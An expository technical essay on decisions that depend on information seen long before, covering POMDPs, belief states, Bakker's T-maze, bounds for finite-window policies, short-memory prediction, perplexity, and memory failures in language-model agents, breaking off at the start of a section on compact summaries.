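# Reasoning over Non-Markov Histories: When Early Information Decides a Later Step

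## What it means for a decision to depend on the distant past

In many tasks, the best action at some step depends on something the agent saw or did long before that can't be inferred from its present surroundings. An agent here is anything that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a robot, a program that has learned a game, or a language model with tools. Suppose a language model is steering a robot arm, and at step 3 it reads that the arm must never pass over the laptop on the bench. Until step 300, the arm sorts parts at the far end of the bench, where the rule doesn't affect its movements. Then the shortest route to the last part passes over the laptop. The camera image shows the laptop but doesn't show the rule, so the model needs what it read at step 3 to know that it must avoid that route.

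This happens in working systems such as the robot-control set-up that *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes, where one conversation runs for hundreds of steps. Every tool call adds its output and every observation adds an image, so by the time the arm nears the obstacle, the model is reading tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), with the constraint somewhere near the top. Besides instructions, *Remember When It Matters* (2026) lists facts about the environment, earlier attempts and why they failed, intermediate discoveries and unfinished subgoals as information that can matter late. An *early cue* is an observation whose information changes the best action only many steps later.

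### History, state and the Markov property

The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the task, in order. At step $t$, the history is $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in its most general form it assigns an action to every possible history.

An agent often does not need its full history to choose the best action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a process as having the *Markov property* when the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can observe that state, the best policy based on it alone does as well as the best policy based on complete histories (McGill University course material, 2026). In a *non-Markov task*, the current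 observation lacks some of the information that the best next action depends on.

Whether a task is Markov depends on what one counts as the state. The physicist N. G. van Kampen, in *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes* (1998), gives the example of a walker on a line who tends to keep going the same way. A walker now at position 5 will probably step to 6 after arriving from 4, and to 4 after arriving from 6, so position alone is not Markov. The same walk is Markov if the state is the pair (present position, previous position). Warren Powell, in *State variables*, makes the same point with a price that depends on the three prices before it. The state is all three prices, and Powell says it is a common mistake to call only the latest one the state and the other two history. Powell also gives a case in which the scoring rule makes earlier steps matter. A traveller crosses a network and wants the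 second-highest cost along the route to be as low as possible. The traveller's location is not enough to choose the next road, because the value of that road depends on the two highest costs so far.

Any process can be made Markov by expanding the state to include the whole history. The next state then depends only on the present one, the action and the new observation, so the process is Markov "by construction", as Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) put it in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*. Powell quotes the probabilist Erhan Çinlar as saying that a large enough state makes any random process Markov. This helps little on its own, because the set of possible histories is infinite and an agent never meets the same full history twice within a task. It learns nothing from one history about the next unless it knows what the two have in common. Van Kampen is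 more pessimistic than Çinlar, and holds that adding variables stops working once the memory extends over all previous steps, as it does in models of long polymer chains that cannot occupy the same space twice. I think the two differ only in that Çinlar's remark sets practical considerations aside and van Kampen's does not.

The practical question is how small a sufficient state can be. A *sufficient summary* is a function of the history that keeps everything needed to choose the best action. Powell finds nearly the same idea in a 1963 paper by the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who described the state as "the minimal amount of information about the past history".

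### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of the problem, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), came from control theory and operations research. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, studied how to control a process whose state the controller cannot see. Kaelbling and her co-authors later connected that work with artificial intelligence. In a POMDP, the hidden state is Markov, and the agent sees only signals of it. When the agent takes action $a$, the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent then observes $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$. A reward function completes the model.

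An agent that knows $T$ and $O$ can keep a *belief state* $b$, the probability of each hidden state given the whole history. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the move, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the agent's latest observation more likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

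Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and walls at the ends stop the agent. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square. After it moves east without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 on squares 1, 2 and 4. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although its observations were all the same, the agent now has a fair idea of where it is because it has combined what it saw with what it did.

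The belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further fact about the past would raise its expected reward. Knowing only the most probable state is not enough, because a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess. But computing the belief state requires $T$ and $O$, which a language model repairing a large program does not have, so for such agents it serves more as a standard of comparison than as a method.

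A cruder method is the *recent window*, which keeps the last $m$ observations and actions and drops the rest. In deep reinforcement learning this is called frame stacking (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025, *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*). In general a window is not a sufficient summary. Computing a belief from it requires an assumption about the hidden state at the window's first step, and that assumption may be wrong. In some processes new observations soon correct the error, a property known as filter stability. Lengthening the window is computationally demanding, because the number of possible windows grows exponentially with $m$. With four possible observations, and ignoring actions, there are about a million windows of length 10 and a trillion of length 20.

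### The T-maze

The standard test case for early cues is a maze that Bakker designed in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) to isolate memory from every other difficulty. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. The remaining corridor squares all produce the same observation. The junction produces a different one, but it is the same whether the goal is north or south. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, while the wrong turn or standing still gives a reward of −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor length $N$ from 5 to 70.

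In Bakker's version the sign is always right. Suppose instead that it is right with probability 0.9, that the goal is equally likely to lie on either side, and that the sign points north. The belief that the goal is north becomes

$$b(\text{north}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Now the agent takes a step. The goal does not move, and the corridor looks the same wherever the goal is, so the observation has probability 1 in either case:

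$$b'(\text{north}) = \frac{1 \times 0.9}{1 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The same calculation repeats at every square, and at the junction the belief is still 0.9. A policy that has stored the cue turns north, which is correct 90% of the time. With Bakker's rewards, its average reward is 3.59.

A window of $m$ observations still reaches the sign at the junction only if $m$ is at least $N+1$. If it is shorter, and the agent has walked straight down the corridor, the window has the same contents whichever way the sign pointed. The policy must therefore turn north with the same probability $q$ in both cases, and it wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $q$ is. Its average reward is 1.95. (There is a loophole. If the window includes actions, the agent can bump into the north wall every few steps to remind itself of the cue, at a cost of 0.1 a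 bump.)

Scores averaged over steps barely differ between a policy that kept the cue and one that lost it. In a corridor of length 70, the agent makes 71 decisions, and both policies get the first 70 right. The share of correct moves is 99.9% for the policy that kept the cue and 99.3% for the one that lost it. A single bit is a sufficient summary of the history here, however long the corridor is, while a window has to hold all 71 observations to preserve the cue.

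In Bakker's other test, an agent balances a pole on a cart using two push actions, whose directions are swapped in some episodes. During the first second, a signal indicates which arrangement applies. The signal then disappears, but the agent has to keep balancing the pole indefinitely, so a window of any fixed length eventually no longer includes the signal.

Recurrent neural networks can carry a fact forward without storing the history, because they feed part of their own activity back in at the next step. Bakker used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that learn when to store, release and erase information. The LSTM solved the T-maze in all ten runs for corridors up to length 50. Such a network can easily hold one bit, but learning from much later rewards which bit to hold is hard. Later researchers measure these two demands separately, as memory length and credit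 assignment length.

### Not kept, not found, not used

The short-window policy fails in the T-maze because the cue is no longer in its window. A language-model agent can fail at the same junction for more reasons. Whether it does depends largely on its *harness*, the program around the model that supplies its tools, runs its actions and controls its input.

Whatever condensed the history may have left the information out. Many harnesses use a *rolling summary*, a text that replaces older history and changes as the task goes on, and a detail dropped from it is lost unless a copy survives elsewhere. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which fails to keep how severe the allergy is. The full sentence may also be in a database but missing from the search results, which is a failure of *recall*,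 the fetching of stored history back into view. Or the model may have the full sentence in its context and still recommend pad thai with peanuts.

Telling these errors apart requires access to the store as well as the answer. Garg and colleagues check in a fixed order: whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether the critical detail survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the model then used it to answer correctly. The first check that fails identifies the type of error. On a hand-graded sample, the language model that applied these checks identified the type correctly 98.4% of the time.

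Other papers categorize failures differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts a memory stored without enough detail as a retrieval failure, although no search could have recovered the missing detail. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents use what they learned earlier to fill in a tool's settings, and it separates "Retrieval Miss" from "Retrieved-but-Unused". With stronger memory systems, a larger share of failures involves information that the system retrieved but the model ignored. Missed retrievals are still the largest group, even for strong systems.

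Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) give the clearest evidence that models can have a fact and not use it. In *Know It, Act on It*, they planted 1,000 user preferences in long conversation histories and tested each one twice. The "Know" test was a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The "Act" test was a request that the preference should affect but that didn't mention the preference, such as asking for a spring picnic plan. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall, and they did worst on health and therapy preferences.

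That gap shows that models with the whole conversation in view failed to use information they had. It is harder to interpret for systems that retrieve memories from a store, because the picnic request is a different query from the allergy question and may retrieve different memories. Some of these systems' apparent failures to use a memory could be failures to retrieve it.

A similar doubt applies to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), which found that agents on retail customer-service tasks made 88.0 to 97.9% of the look-ups their tasks required, at every task length. The paper concludes that long tasks fail in execution rather than retrieval. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but a look-up shows only that the agent saw the answer once. The answer may no longer have been in its context when the agent needed it.

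### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field uses three terms almost interchangeably. A long-horizon task is one that needs many decisions. Long context is a property of the model, and means that it can read a lot of text in one call (it has a large *context window*). Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session remains available at a later one. Any of these can occur without the others. A model with a small context window can work through a long task if its harness summarises as it goes. A model with a large window has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from earlier ones. A system that stores a user's preferences between short chats has long-term memory without doing long tasks.

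Dependence on the distant past is also separate from the length of a task. A beginner may take a hundred turns to solve a Rubik's cube with all its faces in view, yet the next good turn depends only on the cube's current state. A T-maze with a five-square corridor takes only a few steps but is still non-Markov. Length makes the dependence harder to handle because an early cue has more steps in which to fall out of the window and more material to bury it. Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *SAM* that in "non-Markov long-horizon tasks", early information may look peripheral when the agent meets it and turn out to be critical later. A summariser working at step 10 therefore has to guess what the agent will need at step 300.

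A context window large enough for the whole history removes the need for that guess, but it does not ensure that the model uses the information in it. The histories that Feng and colleagues built average about 30,000 tokens, well within the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Given the full history, that model acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could recall. It acted on 54.6% when used with Mem0, a memory system that extracts individual facts and retrieves a few at a time. The two rates cover different sets of preferences, because each counts only those the system recalled, but Mem0 also recalled more. The robot arm's constraint also stays in the conversation throughout, but the system's designers chose not to rely on that. Their tools store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and check the route before the arm moves.

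## Proofs about acting and predicting from recent events alone

In a T-maze with a long corridor, an agent that keeps only its last $m$ observations and actions does no better than chance at the junction, but in many other tasks such an agent does almost as well as one that remembers everything. Most of the theorems that explain the difference depend on filter stability, which means that belief states started from different priors converge as new observations arrive. One theorem about prediction doesn't require filter stability. It shows that a short window is enough to predict a very wide range of sequences well on average, however old their dependencies are. That doesn't ensure good decisions, because an agent with a short memory can have a tiny average error and still get the one decision that matters wrong half the time.

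### Treating the window as a state

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent can see the state, and standard algorithms solve small MDPs quickly. When the state is hidden, one can still use those algorithms by treating every possible window as a state. Jordan and Kamgarpour call the result a superstate MDP. With two possible observations, two possible actions and $m = 3$, there are $2^3 \times 2^2 = 32$ full windows. After each action, the newest observation and action enter the window and the oldest drop out.

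The transition probabilities are the difficulty, because the chance of each next observation depends on the hidden state, and two histories that end in the same window can lead to different beliefs about that state. Real windows therefore do not follow a Markov process, and defining the superstate MDP requires an assumption about what came before the window.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, show where that assumption enters. They represent the agent's situation as its belief about the hidden state when the window begins, paired with the contents of the window. This pair loses no information about the current hidden state, because Bayes' rule can turn it into the current belief. They then replace the earlier belief with the same fixed distribution for every history, so that only the window varies.

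The resulting error at step $t$ is the distance between two beliefs that have received the same recent observations and actions, one starting from the true old belief and the other from the fixed distribution. Let $L_t$ be the expected distance under the worst policy. Kara and Yüksel prove that the best policy for the window process costs at most

$$\frac{2\lVert c\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

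more than the best policy with the full history. Here $\lVert c\rVert_\infty$ is the largest cost of a single step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a cost one step later relative to a cost now. (The formula counts costs only from the moment the first window is full.) A longer window helps to the extent that it makes $L_t$ small, and this is where filter stability comes in.

Suppose a hidden switch is either on or off. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.75, and a sensor then reads it correctly with probability 0.75. One agent starts out certain that the switch is on, and another that it is off. After one step and a reading of "on", their probabilities for "on" are 0.9 and 0.5. After a second "on" reading they are 0.875 and 0.75, and after a third they are 0.868 and 0.833. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, then 0.125, then 0.035. Any other pair of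 starting beliefs would end up closer, so if an agent had lost all information from before these three steps, its probability for "on" would be off by at most 0.035.

Kara and Yüksel also prove that an agent can learn the window policy from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, converges when it uses windows as states, even though the windows are not Markov. The agent must try every action in every window infinitely often, and the experience it needs grows exponentially with the window's length.

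### How long a window the theorem asks for

Jordan and Kamgarpour give a guarantee with explicit numbers for the window length and the amount of data, under two assumptions. The mixing assumption is that, under every action, the hidden state moves from any state to any state, including itself, with probability at least $\alpha$. The noise assumption is that every observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every hidden state. With $S$ hidden states, they set $\rho = S\alpha\beta$.

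Their algorithm acts at random for a long time, counts how often each window follows each other window, and computes the best policy for the estimated process. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then with high probability the expected discounted reward of the resulting policy falls short of that of the best policy with the full history by at most the sum of two terms. The estimation term is $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the error in the estimated probabilities. The window term is

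$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

More data shrinks the estimation term, but only down to a floor that depends on $m$, and it does not shrink the window term. For a fixed window, the amount of data needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as when the agent can see the state. Earlier analyses of windows gave $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The switch has two states and two observations, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.25$. Give the agent two actions and set $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $\rho = 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, and the window term is

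$$\frac{4 \times 0.875^{\,m-1}}{0.1^2} = 400 \times 0.875^{\,m-1}.$$

Total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can be more than 20 worse than another. The window term stays above 20 until $m = 24$, so the theorem's bound is uninformative for shorter windows. The term is 1.12 at $m = 45$ and first falls below 1 at $m = 46$, where it is 0.98. With $A$ actions, the number of steps of experience the theorem requires contains the factor $(A/\beta)^{2m}$, which at $m = 46$ is $8^{92}$, or about $10^{83}$.

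An agent may need far fewer than 46 observations to deal with the switch. After three readings, beliefs that started out certain of opposite states were within 0.035 of each other. The theorem's window length is sufficient for every process with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and most of those processes need a much shorter one.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's simulation also shows the difference. In their *Probe* environment, a hidden two-valued state persists with probability 0.95 at each step. The agent can spend a step on a probe that usually reveals the state, or take one of two actions that gain or lose reward depending on the observation. For small windows, the best policy probes once, acts on the result for $m$ steps and probes again. The best achievable value rose as the window grew from 1 to 5, and the learned policies reached it with enough data. At all five lengths, the window term is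 larger than the range of possible values.

The proof also has a weakness. Jordan and Kamgarpour define filter stability as a gap that shrinks at every observation, and they derive it from their two assumptions. This holds in the switch example, but the assumptions do not guarantee it in general. Suppose the switch stays in the same position with probability 0.95 and the sensor is right with probability 0.95. An agent that starts undecided and reads "off" once gives "on" a probability of 0.05, while one that has read "off" many times in a row gives it 0.003. If both then read "on", their probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.51, so the gap triples.

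*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) proves, under very similar assumptions, that later readings close the gap again, shrinking it geometrically over many steps. The proof uses the Hilbert metric, which measures distance by ratios of probabilities rather than differences. The exponential form of Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound therefore still holds, though its constants may need correction.

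### Cues that never go out of date

The T-maze violates the mixing assumption. The goal stays on the same side for the whole episode, so the probability of moving from "goal north" to "goal south" is zero. Then $\alpha = 0$ and $\rho = 0$, so the window term is $4/(1-\gamma)^2$ at every window length, and the theorem gives no guarantee for this task. The noise assumption also fails, because a corridor square never produces the junction's observation.

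Changing the maze so that the theorem applies shows what the mixing assumption excludes. Let the goal switch sides with probability 0.05 at every step. An agent that saw a perfectly reliable sign 70 steps ago should now believe in the indicated side with probability

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{70} \approx 0.5003.$$

Mixing assumptions like this one describe tasks in which old information goes out of date, which is the only reason an agent that forgot the sign loses almost nothing. They don't cover information that stays relevant, such as a peanut allergy or a rule that a robot arm must never pass over the laptop. Jordan and Kamgarpour acknowledge that without some form of forgetting, guarantees for windows seem "hopeless", because important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

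Weaker conditions exist. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use one that allows some transitions to have probability zero. It depends on the *Dobrushin coefficient*, which measures how much the possible next states overlap. For two starting states, one compares their probabilities for each next state and adds up the smaller of the two. The coefficient is the lowest such total over all pairs of starting states. Kara and Yüksel give the example

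$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 3/4 & 0 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

in which each row holds the probabilities from one starting state. Rows 1 and 2 overlap by 2/3, rows 1 and 3 by 7/12, and rows 2 and 3 by only 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the next state does not depend on the present one at all.

Let $\delta(T)$ be the coefficient of the transitions under the least favourable action, and $\delta(Q)$ that of the sensor. By a theorem of McDonald and Yüksel, the expected gap between two beliefs shrinks at each step by at least the factor

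$$(1-\delta(T))\,(2-\delta(Q))$$

whenever that factor is below 1. For the original switch, both coefficients are 0.5 and the factor is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. Putting this rate into Kara and Yüksel's loss formula gives a bound of $400 \times 0.75^N$ for a window that reaches back $N$ steps. It falls below 1 at $N = 21$, so 22 observations now suffice where the other theorem asked for 46.

Demirci and colleagues work through several cases. In one, there are four hidden states, some transitions are impossible, and the sensor errs with probability $\epsilon$. The loss bound is multiplied by $1-\epsilon$ with each extra step of window. In another, a machine breaks down, a repair fixes it, and its sensor errs, each with probability 0.3. The bound on the gap is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.98^N$, so halving it requires a window 35 steps longer.

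In the four-state case, a noisier sensor gives a better bound. These proofs rely on the random movement of the hidden state to bring beliefs together. An informative reading can temporarily push beliefs apart, as it did with the 95% sensor, but a reading that gives little information cannot.

The T-maze also fails the weaker condition. "Goal north" and "goal south" have no next state in common, so $\delta(T) = 0$ and the factor is $2 - \delta(Q)$, which is at least 1.

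Papers from 2026 extend the window method to new settings but still assume filter stability. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* applies it to games with several agents, each of which sees only its own recent history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* adds constraints that the agent must satisfy, and shows that a window distorts both the rewards and which policies count as permissible. If the filter is stable, both distortions shrink geometrically as the window gets longer. The paper leaves weakening the stability assumption to future work.

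### Sensors that keep reporting the state

A window can also be enough in a world that never changes, provided that the agent's sensors go on giving it information about the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, build on this idea. Their condition, *observability*, is that different beliefs about the state must lead to different expectations about what the agent will see. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

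$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ implies, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. (Golowich and colleagues write it as $\gamma$, which already stands for the discount factor here.) A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa = 1/2$.

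The condition does not restrict how the state moves. Golowich and colleagues regard this as its main advantage, because an engineer can often add a better sensor but can rarely change the system's dynamics. They prove that if one belief starts correct and the other starts uniform, the expected distance between them after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\kappa^4)^t S$. For a two-state system with $\kappa = 1/2$, this bound drops below 0.1 after 47 steps, even if the state never changes.

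Earlier work had shown only that the error decays polynomially, so the window had to grow polynomially with the length of the task. With exponential decay, the window needs to grow only logarithmically. The resulting planning algorithm runs in *quasipolynomial* time, meaning that the exponent of its running time grows like a logarithm of the size of the problem. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Their planner must be given the transition and observation probabilities, but *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the approach to agents that have to learn them.

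Suppose that the squares of the T-maze's corridor were numbered, and that each had an arrow that pointed to the goal's side with probability 0.6. The goal still never moves, but now $\kappa = 0.2$. An agent could forget the sign at the entrance and turn the way most of the recent arrows pointed. It would be right about 83% of the time using the last 21 arrows and about 93% using the last 51. In Bakker's maze, the observations along the corridor are the same whether the goal is north or south, so $\kappa = 0$ and the theorem does not apply. Most early cues in practice are more like Bakker's sign than these arrows. For example, a user who has stated an allergy once does not repeat it in every message.

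*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies POMDPs that are *$m$-step decodable*, meaning that a window of the last $m$ observations and the actions between them always determines the true state. For example, a single camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, whereas two successive images show both. In such a task the windows form an MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is also the best policy overall.

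The number of samples needed for learning still rises steeply with $m$. With $O$ observations and $A$ actions, treating windows as states requires a number of samples proportional to $O^m A^m$. Efroni and colleagues have an algorithm that removes the dependence on $O$, which matters when the observations are camera images, but they also prove that every algorithm needs a factor of $A^m$ on at least one task in the class. For example, suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of $m$ button presses and gives no feedback before that. The last $m$ presses determine its state completely, but someone who doesn't know the code may have to try most of the $A^m$ sequences.

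A T-maze is decodable only if the window reaches back to the sign. With four actions and a corridor of 70 squares, $A^m$ is then at least $4^{71}$, or about $6 \times 10^{42}$. But that figure applies to the hardest tasks with such a window, and the T-maze is not one of them, because its only difficulty is remembering one bit to the end of the corridor. Bakker's recurrent network learned to do this.

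### The general case

Planning under partial observation is extremely hard when the problem has no special structure, even for a planner that knows all the probabilities. Golowich and colleagues review the results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. Researchers later proved that even approximating the best achievable value to within a constant is PSPACE-hard. If a task goes on forever with discounted rewards, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

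Planning can be hard even when the agent's memory is restricted. Finding the best policy that looks only at the current observation is NP-hard, and that policy may be arbitrarily worse than the best one with a full history. It is also not always possible to compute a good policy in advance and store it. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some tasks have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description.

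These are worst-case results, and the tasks used to prove them can be quite artificial. Golowich and colleagues point out that the agent in one of the 1987 constructions receives no information about the hidden state. The results rule out a fast method that works for every POMDP, but a particular task with an early cue can still be easy. For example, the T-maze is very easy for an agent that stores the right bit.

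### Predicting the next observation

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, consider a simpler problem with no actions. A predictor watches a sequence and gives probabilities for the next observation. They compare the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ observations with the best one that sees the entire past. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the short-memory predictor's average extra surprise per observation, in bits.

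Their result depends on one property of the sequence, the *mutual information* $I$ between its past and its future, meaning the number of bits that knowing the past tells one about the future. Proposition 1 of the paper is that the average error of the short-memory predictor is at most

$$\frac{I}{\ell}.$$

In the proof, if the short-memory predictor predicts an observation badly, the distant past must have contained information about that observation. Once the observation arrives, it brings some of that information into the window, which helps with later predictions. The distant past can contribute only $I$ bits, which limits how much error can accumulate.

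To make this precise, Sharan and colleagues cut the sequence into blocks of length $\ell$ and apply the chain rule for mutual information to a block that starts at time $\tau$:

$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+\ell-1} I(\text{past before }\tau;\; x_t \mid x_\tau, \ldots, x_{t-1}) \;\le\; I.$$

Each term is the information that the past before $\tau$ adds about $x_t$ once the block so far is known. At every step in the block, the window reaches back at least to $\tau$, so the short-memory predictor's error is no larger than the corresponding term. The $\ell$ errors therefore add up to at most $I$, and their average is at most $I/\ell$.

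This argument does not require old information to go out of date. If a hidden Markov model (a hidden state that evolves by itself and produces observations) has $n$ states, then $I$ is at most $\log n$. With 1,024 hidden states, $I$ is at most 10 bits, so predictions from a window of 100 observations have an average error of at most 0.1 bit, whether the state mixes quickly, slowly or never.

Sharan and colleagues illustrate the last case with a model whose $n$ states form a ring. The model moves one state along the ring at each step and repeats the same string of $n$ binary digits. It never mixes, because its current position determines its position at every later step. A predictor can still do well with a window of about $\log n$ digits, because that many digits are usually enough to tell where in the ring the model is.

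Sharan and colleagues also prove that the window cannot be much shorter in general. For some hidden Markov models with $n$ states, no predictor can bring its average error below $\varepsilon$ with a window shorter than a constant times $\log n/\varepsilon$, however much computing power it has. When each observation can take $d$ values, estimating the probabilities for such windows by counting takes about $d^{\log n/\varepsilon}$ observations. They show that for some models every efficient algorithm needs a comparable amount of data, if a conjecture about the difficulty of certain constraint problems is true. A predictor with unlimited computing time could learn from far less data, because a hidden Markov model has only about $n^2 + nd$ parameters.

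### A tiny average error and a wrong decision

Proposition 1 does not imply that an agent with a short memory will do well in most tasks. For example, an episode might have 1,000 steps, with the step number included in every observation. The first observation also contains a random bit, the next 998 contain only the step number, and the last one repeats the bit. Just before the last step, the agent has to say what the bit is.

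A predictor with a window of 100 observations makes no errors on the 998 empty steps. At step 1,000 it can only give each value a probability of one half, which costs it one bit compared with a predictor that remembers the beginning. Averaged over the episode, that is

$$\frac{1\ \text{bit}}{1{,}000\ \text{steps}} = 0.001\ \text{bit per step},$$

well within the 0.01 bit that Proposition 1 allows. The agent that relies on this predictor names the right bit half the time, while an agent that remembers the first observation is always right. If the episode had a million steps, the average prediction error would shrink to a millionth of a bit, and the agent would still be guessing.

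Bakker's T-maze is even more extreme, because the sign provides no information about any later observation up to the decision. Forgetting the sign therefore doesn't make those observations any harder to predict, but the agent loses all the extra reward it could have earned by remembering it.

The error can be small on average but large at the junction. The theorems about acting avoid this problem because they control the error at every step. Kara and Yüksel's formula contains a separate term $L_t$ for each moment, and Jordan and Kamgarpour bound the error for each window, however rare it is. This requirement is much stronger than a small average error, which is why those theorems need filter stability and Proposition 1 does not.

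Sharan and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their own theorem. They consider the result very good news for financial forecasting, where people care about average error. For language and other areas where distant connections carry the meaning, they suggest reading it as a negative result, which shows that "average error is not a good metric for training and evaluating models". A simple model that cannot represent any long-range connection may still score well.

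### Perplexity and distant text

The usual score for a language model, *perplexity*, is based on an average of this kind. It is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Suppose a text has about 2 bits of unavoidable surprise per token, or a perplexity of 4. A model with one extra bit of surprise on one token in every thousand would have a perplexity of about 4.003. Few people would notice the difference, even if that token were the answer to a user's only question.

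Experiments from 2021 to 2024 found that perplexity responds to distant text, but only weakly and in ways that are hard to interpret. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) tested the effect of shuffling the text more than 2,000 tokens before the point of prediction, or replacing it with random text. Neither change had much effect on overall perplexity, and shuffling lowered it slightly. This average concealed the distant text's benefit for a small subset of tokens, including some that had already appeared in it. Removing the earlier appearances of those tokens made the model worse at predicting them.

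Later models could process much more text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) says almost all earlier studies reported that perplexity kept falling as models received more context, in some cases even between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper notes that human writers seldom refer back that far, except to pick up something they foreshadowed, and examines which tokens account for the improvement. Many small gains on ordinary words could lower average perplexity as much as a few large gains on words that depend on an early fact, but only the large gains would show that the model can use an early cue.

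*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared perplexity with task performance for three models with long context windows. Perplexity was a poor guide to how well they answered questions about long texts or summarised them. LLaMA2, an older model that can read only 4,096 tokens at once, had about the same perplexity as the long-context models, although it could not handle the long texts at all. We would expect this from Proposition 1, since most tokens in most texts are predictable from the few thousand before them. The models in these studies are now old, but perplexity is averaged over tokens in the same way for newer ones.

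Sharan and colleagues suggested in 2016 that researchers could score a predictor only at chosen steps, as a question-answering test does, so that it could not do well just by getting easy predictions right. They also considered keeping the average but giving rare observations more weight than words like "the". They were less confident about this option because they suspected a version of their theorem would also hold for the weighted average.

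## Proofs about replacing the history with a compact summary

A window drops observations purely by age, whereas a summary can keep the sign in a T-maze and drop the rest. The theory of such summaries gives conditions under which a summary can replace the history without loss, and it bounds the loss when a summary only roughly meets those conditions. Information theory sets a minimum size for any summary that an agent has to write before it knows what information it will need.

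### What a summary has to preserve

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, state two conditions. Let $z_t$ be the summary that the agent computes from its history $h_t$. The reward condition is that the summary predicts the next reward as well as the history does, for every action:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid z_t, a_t].$$

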